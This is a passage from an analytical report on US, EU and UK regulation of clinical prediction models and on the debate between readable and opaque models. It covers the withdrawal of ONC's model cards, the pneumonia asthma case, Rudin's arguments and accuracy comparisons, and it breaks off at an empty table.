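Developers could also state that information was not available for several entries on the cards, including external validation and performance in local data. A vendor that had never tested its model outside the hospital where it was built could still comply by disclosing that fact. ONC set no minimum for accuracy or fairness either, so buyers had to judge from the disclosures whether a model was good enough.

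The requirement to fill in the entries was narrower than the definition suggests. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it applied to developers only for predictive tools supplied as part of the certified software. For other models, such as a clot model a hospital installed itself, the record system had to let selected users write and revise the entries, but nobody had to fill them in.

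HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse and reduce risks to eight properties of the predictive tools they supplied: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors had to publish a summary of their risk management practices and keep it up to date. The rule addressed whether a person could understand a model only through the intelligibility requirement, and ONC let vendors decide how to meet it.

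### The withdrawal of the model cards

On 29 December 2025, two days short of a year after both duties took effect, ONC proposed to remove them. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review for Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026. Model cards will have been compulsory for almost two years when the requirement ends.

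The office had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule drops 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. The decision support criterion is among those revised. Pennic lists the paragraphs removed from it as those on source attributes, risk management, and the continuing duty to review and update both.

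ONC's reasons shifted a little between the two versions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that in the proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. By October, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC was arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

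The health department's cost estimate is $1.55 billion, which Pennic breaks down as $108.1 million a year, discounted at 7% and continued indefinitely. The estimate covers the whole rule, including the 14 abolished criteria that have nothing to do with prediction models, so it doesn't show the cost of the cards alone.

The claim that clinicians rarely opened the model cards is plausible, since a nurse responding to an alert at night will not stop to read about the demographics of the training data. ONC had expected clinicians to take more interest. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), an ONC leaflet from the month the duty began, urged them to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement after only a year, during which many users may not have known that the cards existed.

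Most of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some objected that ONC was counting the wrong readers, because a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams use the cards, reading them before installation and perhaps again when something goes wrong. The objection fits the hospital survey, in which most hospitals with predictive models had such a committee. A low rate of use therefore proves little. In a hypothetical hospital with 3,000 clinicians and a committee of ten, every committee member could study every card, and the recorded share of potential readers who had opened one would still be below 1%.

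However, the objection shows only that committees could have used the cards, and a comment letter is weak evidence that they did. Stronger evidence would be records of hospitals that rejected a tool, changed a threshold or restricted its use because of information on its card. ONC's cost figures and its argument about bedside use do not address whether committees used the cards, and the opponents rely on what a committee would reasonably want to know.

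Some hospitals lacked basic information before the duty applied. Some survey respondents did not know the developer's name, which is the first entry on the card.

Nonalgorithmic supports its case for disclosure with records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to screen treatment requests before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. These figures come from logging what the software did and what people then decided, so a model card written before installation would not have contained them. The pilot is therefore better evidence for monitoring than for disclosure. Half of the monitoring entries on the card described a vendor's plans rather than results.

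Vendors can still publish cards voluntarily or when hospitals demand them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 entries into their purchase contracts and to require them again with each model update. Large systems can probably get vendors to agree to this. The independent hospitals least likely to test their models also have the least bargaining power, so the loss of a uniform requirement probably affects them most. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention the cards or indicate whether its members will keep them.

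### Duties on the hospitals themselves

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC now points to comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the health department's Office for Civil Rights added a provision on "patient care decision support tools". The provision covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or practice uses to support clinical decisions, from a score on a printed card to a foundation model.

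Since 1 May 2025, this provision has required hospitals and practices to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The Padua clot score falls under the rule because it gives a point to patients aged 70 or over. A hospital could keep using it, since age does affect the risk of clots, but should be able to explain why its use is fair.

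What is reasonable depends on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer told it about possible discrimination. Inputs such as race or sex are easy to find in a readable model because they appear in the formula. With an unreadable model, the hospital needs at least a list of the inputs, which has to come from the developer. One of the 31 source attributes was a statement of whether the model used characteristics such as race, sex or date of birth.

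In a 2024 leaflet, ONC presented the cards partly as a help with this duty. In 2026 it cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason the cards were unnecessary. Both statements can be true only if hospitals can get the information some other way. A list of inputs also does not reveal every problem, because a model with no demographic inputs can still work worse for one group, for example if its members have fewer tests on record. The duty to search for tools does not cover these cases, but the general ban on discrimination does.

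Leaving the matter to other agencies has another weakness. A tool that meets FDA's four criteria is outside device law, so FDA does not review it. *Nonalgorithmic* concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for such tools. That rule concerns unequal treatment, so it gives a hospital no reason to check whether a model is equally inaccurate for everyone.

Accreditation bodies may fill part of the gap. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private organisation that inspects and accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, tell patients about AI where appropriate, protect data, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality after installation, report safety events confidentially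 and train staff. They also announced a voluntary certification for 2026 based on this guidance.

The Joint Commission's approach focuses on how a hospital manages its tools, whatever their type. Under it, a hospital that monitors an uninterpretable sepsis model well would do better than one with a simple score that nobody had checked since installation. Because certification is voluntary and separate from accreditation, the hospitals that apply probably already have committees to oversee these tools.

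### European device law and the AI Act

European device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa and above before sale. A clot score that a doctor could add up on paper therefore needs outside assessment once a company sells it as software for choosing treatment. A hospital that builds software for its own patients can avoid this assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

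The assessment covers safety, performance and clinical evidence, and a manufacturer must supply instructions that state the intended purpose, limitations and remaining risks. The Regulation does not favor readable models.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds further duties. AI software that needs outside assessment as a medical device is automatically "high-risk" under the Act, which separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, here hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, robustness, foreseeable risks, performance for particular groups and the data it needs. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

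Interpreting an output requires less than following the calculation behind it. A doctor can interpret a predicted risk of 6% without knowing the model's weights if she knows that about six in 100 such patients have the outcome and that the model has been tested on patients like hers. The words "where applicable" also support the weaker reading, since they would make little sense if every system had to provide explanations. Some lawyers and researchers still read Article 13 as requiring explainable models, and no court has yet settled the question.

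Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Experiments with clinicians can test whether an on-screen explanation reduces that tendency.

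Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, so a patient could use it after an emergency triage decision but not after a sepsis or clot alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The patient receives the explanation after the event, and the hospital can provide it without a readable model if it can say what the software contributed and what the staff decided.

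The 2024 text set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed systems, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply in December 2026 to software that is high-risk as a medical device. For triage systems, they apply by then under the original timetable but not under the proposed one, so a hospital buying such a system would need to check the consolidated text. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a reform of device law that would stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices.

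The Act's definition of AI could favour simple models. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission named linear and logistic regression among established methods that may fall outside this definition because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The passage is about systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimisation, so it is unclear whether it would exclude a fitted clinical model such as VTE-AI, and the guidelines do not bind courts. If such models were excluded, a company could avoid Articles 13 and 14 by choosing logistic regression, though device law would still apply. The same choice made no difference under HTI-1, which covered anything that learned relationships from data.

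### Explanations to patients under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that significantly affect them and are based *solely* on automated processing. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers long disagreed on whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

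In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on the explanation a person can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to obtain the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result could be. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

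In medicine, the ruling suggests that publishing a model's formula is not enough to explain a decision. The invented clot model from the beginning of this report gives a risk of 5.7% to a patient with a prior clot, active cancer and a central line. Most patients would not understand the model's weights. The Court might accept the explanation that without the prior clot the estimate would have been 2.2%, below the threshold of 3.6%, so no alert would have appeared. Software can produce this explanation as easily for a neural network as for a logistic regression, by changing one input and running the model again.

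Few clinical alerts come within these rules, because a doctor or nurse normally decides what to do. However, in an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the Court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If hospital staff followed nearly every alert without further thought, the alerts might therefore count as automated decisions. The hospital's best protection would be a record showing that clinicians regularly examine alerts and sometimes disagree with them.

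### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates software under its own Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually counts decision support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, which includes simple calculations. A program that adds up a Padua score for a doctor would therefore probably qualify, unlike a paper version of the score. Much of this software still falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move many products into higher classes that require outside assessment.

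The MHRA has so far issued principles on transparency. In June 2024 it published a set with the FDA and Health Canada for devices that use machine learning. The three regulators recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance, benefits, risks and known gaps, and about the logic behind an output when that information is available. The MHRA also made interpretability a work package, called Project Glass Box, in its software reform programme. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

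Two binding National Health Service (NHS) clinical safety standards require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the NHS organisation that installs it to identify the hazards it could create, keep a log of them and have a qualified clinician sign off the result. These duties apply to readable scores and neural networks alike, and a hospital can't fulfil them properly without information from the manufacturer about how the system fails.

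## Arguments for and against models that can be read directly

Hospitals can legally buy a model that nobody can read. People disagree about whether they should, and both sides cite a set of pneumonia models from the 1990s.

### The pneumonia models and the asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals to build eight models that predicted death in hospital. The models could use 46 facts from the start of the stay, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The team fitted them on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about one in ten of whom had died.

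The smallest model was a logistic regression with nine variables, and the neural network had about 600 weights. The models hardly differed in the death rate among patients they would have classified as safe, which was the measure that mattered for the project. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

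Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the models could not show what happens to people who stay at home. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project, which Caruana had worked on, that used eight methods to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying. One method learned if-then rules, including a rule that asthma lowers that risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home asthmatics who needed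 hospital treatment.

The project chose logistic regression over neural networks, although on one of its datasets the network had an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team knew how to fix the asthma problem in a network, for instance by removing the asthma input, but they worried about patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women also got more intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and nobody would have noticed.

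The researchers found the asthma error in a readable rule and inferred that the network shared it. The case is often retold as if they had found the error in an opaque model, and Padmanabhan and colleagues describe it as an error by a black-box model. Caruana and colleagues called the inference certain in 2015, but Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. The researchers could easily have checked by switching the asthma input on and off for the same patient and comparing the network's predictions. This test works for any model, but only for a pattern somebody already suspects.

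The rule learner was not very readable either. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that when rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested had 90 to 427 rules, with an average of 204. A person could understand the asthma rule on its own, but would have struggled to work out what the whole set predicted for a particular patient with asthma.

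The rules also left out some patterns. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, described below, to the same data. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that nobody noticed the chest pain pattern or a similar one for heart disease in the 1990s because the rule learner had no rules about them.

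An expert who sees that a model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the risk. But the size of the correction is a guess, because the data contain no asthmatics who stayed at home. Deleting the term may also leave part of the pattern in related terms, such as wheezing. The corrected model will probably have a slightly lower AUROC on old records, because the asthmatics in those records did die less often, so a committee that chose between the two versions by AUROC would probably choose the uncorrected, more dangerous model.

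Whether the original model was wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide what care patients should get.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that opaque models are usually unnecessary.

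She points out that a post hoc explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, a hospital could use the explanation instead of the original. So an explanation of a model that is too complex to read must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the original for 90% of patients, a doctor doesn't know whether a particular patient belongs to the other 10%, and so can't fully trust any of the explanations.

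An explanation model that agrees with the original model on every patient could still misrepresent how it works, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, saw that their imitation used race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In a hospital, an explanation could attribute a high sepsis score to a patient's test results when the model was responding to the number of tests the doctors had ordered.

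This argument applies most directly to explanations that imitate a model. It applies less to Shapley values, which divide the model's own prediction among its inputs, though they also don't show how the model calculated it.

Rudin's second claim is that accuracy and readability do not have to conflict, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or a blood value. She gives a technical reason, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a collection of possible models F, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is nearly as low as the best one's:

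R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Here ε is the loss of accuracy one is willing to accept. Because any dataset is finite, it usually can't single out one best model, and many different models may fit it about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is that a simple model can closely approximate one of them. In that case a simple, accurate model exists, though finding it may take a lot of computing.

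Rudin presents this as a theory about what is likely. Her evidence that the set is often large is that very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data. The pneumonia study fits this pattern, since its ten-parameter regression came within one percentage point of the neural network. Other prediction tasks may not, and only comparing models on the data in question can show whether they do.

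Equally accurate models may also differ in which inputs matter, as the Vanderbilt clot models did with the central line. A doctor who reads one of them learns how that model works, but another might rely on different inputs. Rudin nonetheless regards this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes medical sense. In the pneumonia case, they would choose a model in which asthma raises the risk, if ε is large enough to include one.

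Rudin also claims that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, noticing faults in the data and correcting them. This is only one project, and not a medical one, but hospital records have many similar faults.

She concedes that readable models take more expert time to build and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. She proposes a rule that nobody may use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate a readable alternative was. None of the American, European or British rules described above requires either. The weaker version would cost little, and buyers would at least learn how much accuracy they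 gain by giving up readability.

### The case for testing instead

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against insisting on models that can be read directly. People expect experts to explain their advice, and structural engineers can because the theory of bridges is nearly complete, but medical theory is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still unclear. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

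London concludes that doctors should trust careful tests of whether something works over explanations of why it should. A less accurate model misses patients whom a more accurate one would catch, so he calls a general preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

The comparison with drugs supports testing models, but it requires a stricter test than prediction models usually get. Researchers learned that lithium works by giving it to some patients and not to others. A high AUROC on old records is a different kind of evidence, because nobody acted on the predictions. The pneumonia network had the better AUROC, but it might have failed a trial in which doctors used it to decide whom to admit. Such a trial is the fair equivalent of a drug trial, and few models get one. A model also depends on local habits of testing and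 treatment, whereas a drug is much the same in every hospital.

In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and the biomedical data scientist Andrew Beam called it a false hope that current explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. An explanation may show which part of an X-ray or which blood value influenced a prediction, but the doctor still has to decide whether the model used that information sensibly. People tend to assume that it did, so a plausible explanation can reassure a doctor about a wrong prediction. The three researchers consider explanations more useful for checking a model's overall behaviour during development. For patient care, they recommend thorough validation and oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use.

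Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree that explanations provide less understanding than they seem to. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call this "ersatz understanding" because the opaque model still makes the prediction while the doctor believes she understands it better.

Rudin and her critics agree on this point, but she would replace the opaque model, while they would test it more thoroughly.

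In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to London that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one. This gives developers a reason to build the readable one, since a system can't help patients if doctors ignore it. They add that clinicians may be right to prefer it, because the benefit of a prediction depends on how doctors and patients interpret it, and that insisting on the most accurate model could therefore also be a "lethal prejudice".

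The first half of this reply depends on what clinicians do, and the evidence that they favour readable models comes from a few interviews and polls. Doctors might also come to accept an opaque model after training or a year of good results. The second half is stronger, but it also needs evidence that doctors make better decisions when they can follow the calculation.

Reading and testing also catch different mistakes:

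| Problem | Could a person see it by reading the model? | Would a test on another hospital's past records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma appears protective because of intensive treatment | Yes, if the reader knows that asthma is dangerous | Not if that hospital also treats asthmatics intensively |
| The predicted risks are too high for local patients | No | Yes |
| The records use one code for both a normal and a missing heart rate | Yes, in a curve that shows every value | Only if the other hospital codes them differently |
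| A diagnosis used as an input was made after the clot | Sometimes, if its weight is suspiciously large | Not if the other hospital's codes have the same fault |

London and Ghassemi are right that reading a model can't replace validation, since nobody can tell from a formula whether its risks are accurate for the patients in a given hospital. But the first and last rows of the table show serious errors that validation on old records can easily miss, and a trial large enough to reveal them takes far more time and money than reading a list of weights. Reading therefore works best as an early check, and its value depends on the reader knowing enough medicine to recognize an implausible weight.

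### How readable the preferred models are

Logistic regression is the standard example of a readable model, but its weights are easy to misread when the inputs are correlated. Chemotherapy often goes through a central line, so many patients have both cancer and a line. The invented clot model gives these two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose that nearly all the patients in the data had either both or neither. The data could then hardly distinguish those weights from very different ones:

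| Weight for cancer | Weight for central line | Added to z with both | Added with cancer only | Added with line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

All three models give the same risk to a patient with both inputs, but the second seems to show that central lines don't matter, and the third that they protect against clots. The LASSO may keep one of two correlated inputs and drop the other, and a slightly different sample of patients could reverse the choice. The weights correctly describe the calculation, but a reader can't tell from them what would happen if a doctor removed the line. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own readable models, whose curves would change if the models were refitted with a correlated input added or removed.

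Length is another problem. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. The median regression in published EHR research has ten variables, and VTE-AI has 25. Nobody could keep a regression with 80 inputs in mind, particularly if the inputs have different units, because a small weight per heartbeat may then matter more than a large weight for a rare diagnosis. Products of two variables make a regression even harder to follow. The main logistic regression in the pneumonia study had 20 variables and nine such products, including age combined with cancer.

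Even a long regression has the advantage that a computer can list how much each input contributed to a patient's score, largest first, and this list is the actual calculation. But the inputs at the top of the list may explain less than they seem to, as in the readmission model below.

Random forests are harder to classify. A prediction from a forest of 500 trees, each ten questions deep, averages 500 answers reached through up to 5,000 questions about the patient, though the forest's defenders can point out that each tree is a series of plain questions. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes such collections of deep trees, along with neural networks, as difficult to interpret. Padmanabhan and colleagues list regression, single decision trees and short rule lists as interpretable by design, and treat the forest's importance ranking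 as a post hoc explanation.

That classification seems right. If a person has to be able to follow the whole calculation, a forest of ordinary size doesn't qualify, although one with five tiny trees would. The ranking doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the predicted risk. Asthma might well rank as important in a forest fitted to the pneumonia data, and a doctor would probably approve, since she would expect asthma to matter. She couldn't tell from the ranking that the forest linked asthma to lower risk.

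### Additive models

Liang describes choosing a method as choosing which set of possible models to search. Training a neural network searches a huge set, and the model it selects is usually unreadable. Researchers can instead search only among models that people can read, and make that set as flexible as possible.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, which forces its effect into a straight line. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

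log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each f with one input is a curve that can bend or jump to fit the data. The last kind of term depends on two inputs together and can be drawn as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues first fit each curve using many small decision trees. They then look for pairs of inputs that help predict what the curves missed. For pneumonia, they used 46 single inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

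A reader adds up values from the graphs. Each graph averages zero over all patients, so a value of zero means an average effect. For a patient whose risk of dying would be 10% (−2.2 in log odds) if every term were zero, being 86 adds about 0.35 to the log odds, which raises the risk to about 14%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers the risk to about 8%.

The graphs also exposed faults in the data. The heart rate curve looked strange, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored both normal and missing rates as zero, which affected 91% of patients. The age curve jumped at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out chance.

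They also used a much larger set of hospital records, fitting a model of readmission within 30 days to 195,901 patients and testing it on 100,823 patients from the following year. The table gives the AUROC for this task and for pneumonia.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
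| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model nearly matched the boosted trees on readmission and beat every other model on pneumonia. This supports Rudin's claim that a model can be readable without being less accurate, though the evidence comes from one hospital and one research team testing its own method.

The readmission model, however, had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, each with its own graph, which is too many for anyone to look through. Caruana and colleagues instead show the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the first term shown was 40 previous inpatient stays. The six terms add about 1.5 to the log odds, but getting from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes about 5.0. The six graphs therefore account for roughly 30% of the increase, and the rest comes from many smaller terms that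 the doctor would not see. Unlike with a neural network, the doctor could inspect every step, but one who reads only the largest terms still gets only a partial explanation.

### Optimised point scores

Rudin and her colleague Berk Ustun developed RiskSLIM, an algorithm that looks for the best whole-number points directly instead of rounding the weights of a regression. It chooses points b between −10 and 10 for each item so as to minimise

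(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · scoreᵢ)) + λ × (number of items used)

where y is +1 for patients who had the outcome and −1 for the others, and the score is the sum of a patient's points. The first part is the ordinary measure of misfit in logistic regression. The second is a charge for every item, so an item stays in the score only if it reduces the misfit by at least λ. Trying every combination would take far too long, and the algorithm relies on mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. Rudin reports that it can solve problems with a moderate number of variables within minutes, however many patients there are. One of her medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand before using it.

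Rudin's group later developed GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that works on the same principle, and used it to predict deaths in intensive care from hospital records in two large public databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. Its scores did about as well as APACHE IV, the established severity score, with at most a third as many parameters. They also did better than two simpler established scores, OASIS and SAPS II. The algorithm makes practical use of the Rashomon set by producing many scores of nearly equal accuracy for doctors to choose from.

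### Rules written by language models

The newest approach uses a large language model to write prediction rules that then run without it. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first summarises the training data, including which variables seem to predict the outcome. It also prompts the language model for what medical knowledge suggests about each variable, such as a sensible threshold for blood pressure. The language model combines the summary and this knowledge into a short program of plain conditions, for example whether a patient is 65 or older and has a systolic blood pressure below 90. It then makes small changes in response to the program's errors, and the system keeps every working version. The finished program either sends a patient down a series of branches or adds up points.

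Xu and colleagues tested the method on data that included MIMIC, the intensive-care records of a Boston hospital. They report performance comparable to strong conventional methods, with the clearest advantages when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. Medical knowledge plausibly helps most in those cases, because the data alone provide little information. The method also did well in a simulation in which the recorded variables changed over time, since the language model could revise the old rules without starting again. The MIMIC results call for some caution because the database is among the most heavily studied in medicine, and a language model may have been trained on papers that report which variables predict death in it. A hospital's unpublished records would be a better test.

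Asthma would also be a good test of this method. A language model asked about pneumonia would presumably describe asthma as dangerous, while the summary of the Pittsburgh data would indicate the opposite. The revision step corrects the program wherever it does not match the recorded outcomes, and in those records the asthmatics survived. Unless a doctor read the program and objected, the corrections would tend to favour the wrong rule.

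## Comparisons of accuracy between simple and complex models

To measure how much less accurate an interpretable model is than a more complex one, researchers can fit both to the same patients and test them on other patients. The difference is usually close to zero for predictions from a few dozen well-chosen inputs, but it can be large for predictions that draw on many years of a patient's history.

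In these studies, "simple" sometimes means a logistic regression with fewer than a hundred inputs, but it often means boosted trees fitted to thousands of counts, such as how many times each diagnosis appears in the record. Nobody can read those trees, so a study in which they beat a neural network supports using models that need less computation but is little evidence about readable ones.

### Comparisons up to 2018

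*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on a yes-or-no outcome. The papers contain 282 comparisons, most often with single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

They then separated the comparisons by risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design distorted its result. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning had a higher AUROC on average, by 0.34 on the log-odds scale, for example 0.81 instead of 0.75. Common flaws, such as testing a model on patients whose data were used to tune it, inflate the measured accuracy of flexible methods most because those methods adapt most closely to their data.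 Flawed study design therefore probably explains much of the advantage that papers of those years reported.

The 95% confidence interval around the estimated difference of zero runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so if a regression scores 0.75, a more flexible model could score anywhere between 0.71 and 0.78. The studies were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight patients with the outcome per predictor, which gives a flexible model little data to learn from. Because 56 of the 71 papers (79%) did not address calibration, the review could not establish which type of model produced more accurate probabilities.

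Some later reviews compare the average AUROC of published regression models with that of published machine-learning models, which is weaker evidence because the two groups of models come from different patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models averaged 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87) and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). Small samples and overfitting probably explain the wider range for machine learning. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which concerns leaks after stomach cancer surgery, machine-learning models averaged 0.846 and regression models 0.775, but the machine-learning average came from two studies and the regression average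 from four.

In contrast to the small studies, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, gave neural networks patients' entire raw records from more than one US hospital, without choosing variables by hand. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.94 for death in hospital, 0.75–0.76 for unplanned readmission within 30 days and 0.85–0.86 for a long stay.

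For predicting deaths, the main comparison was a logistic regression with 28 inputs based on an early warning score, which reached about 0.85. The networks used both a more flexible method and far more information, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The paper's supplement reports that a regression given the full set of variables came within about 0.02 of the networks, so most of their advantage came from using more of the record.

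### Five models for hospital blood clots

The comparison by Ko and colleagues at Vanderbilt avoids that problem by giving every method the same 82 inputs. The team trained on 132,330 admissions from 2018 to 2020 and tested on 62,546 admissions from January 2021 to June 2022, 864 of which involved a clot. The fifth model in the table averages the predictions of the other four. The net benefit figures are calculated from the published counts of alerts and clots.

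| Model | C statistic in training | C statistic on later admissions | Calibration slope | Alerts at a 2% threshold | Clots caught | Net benefit per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
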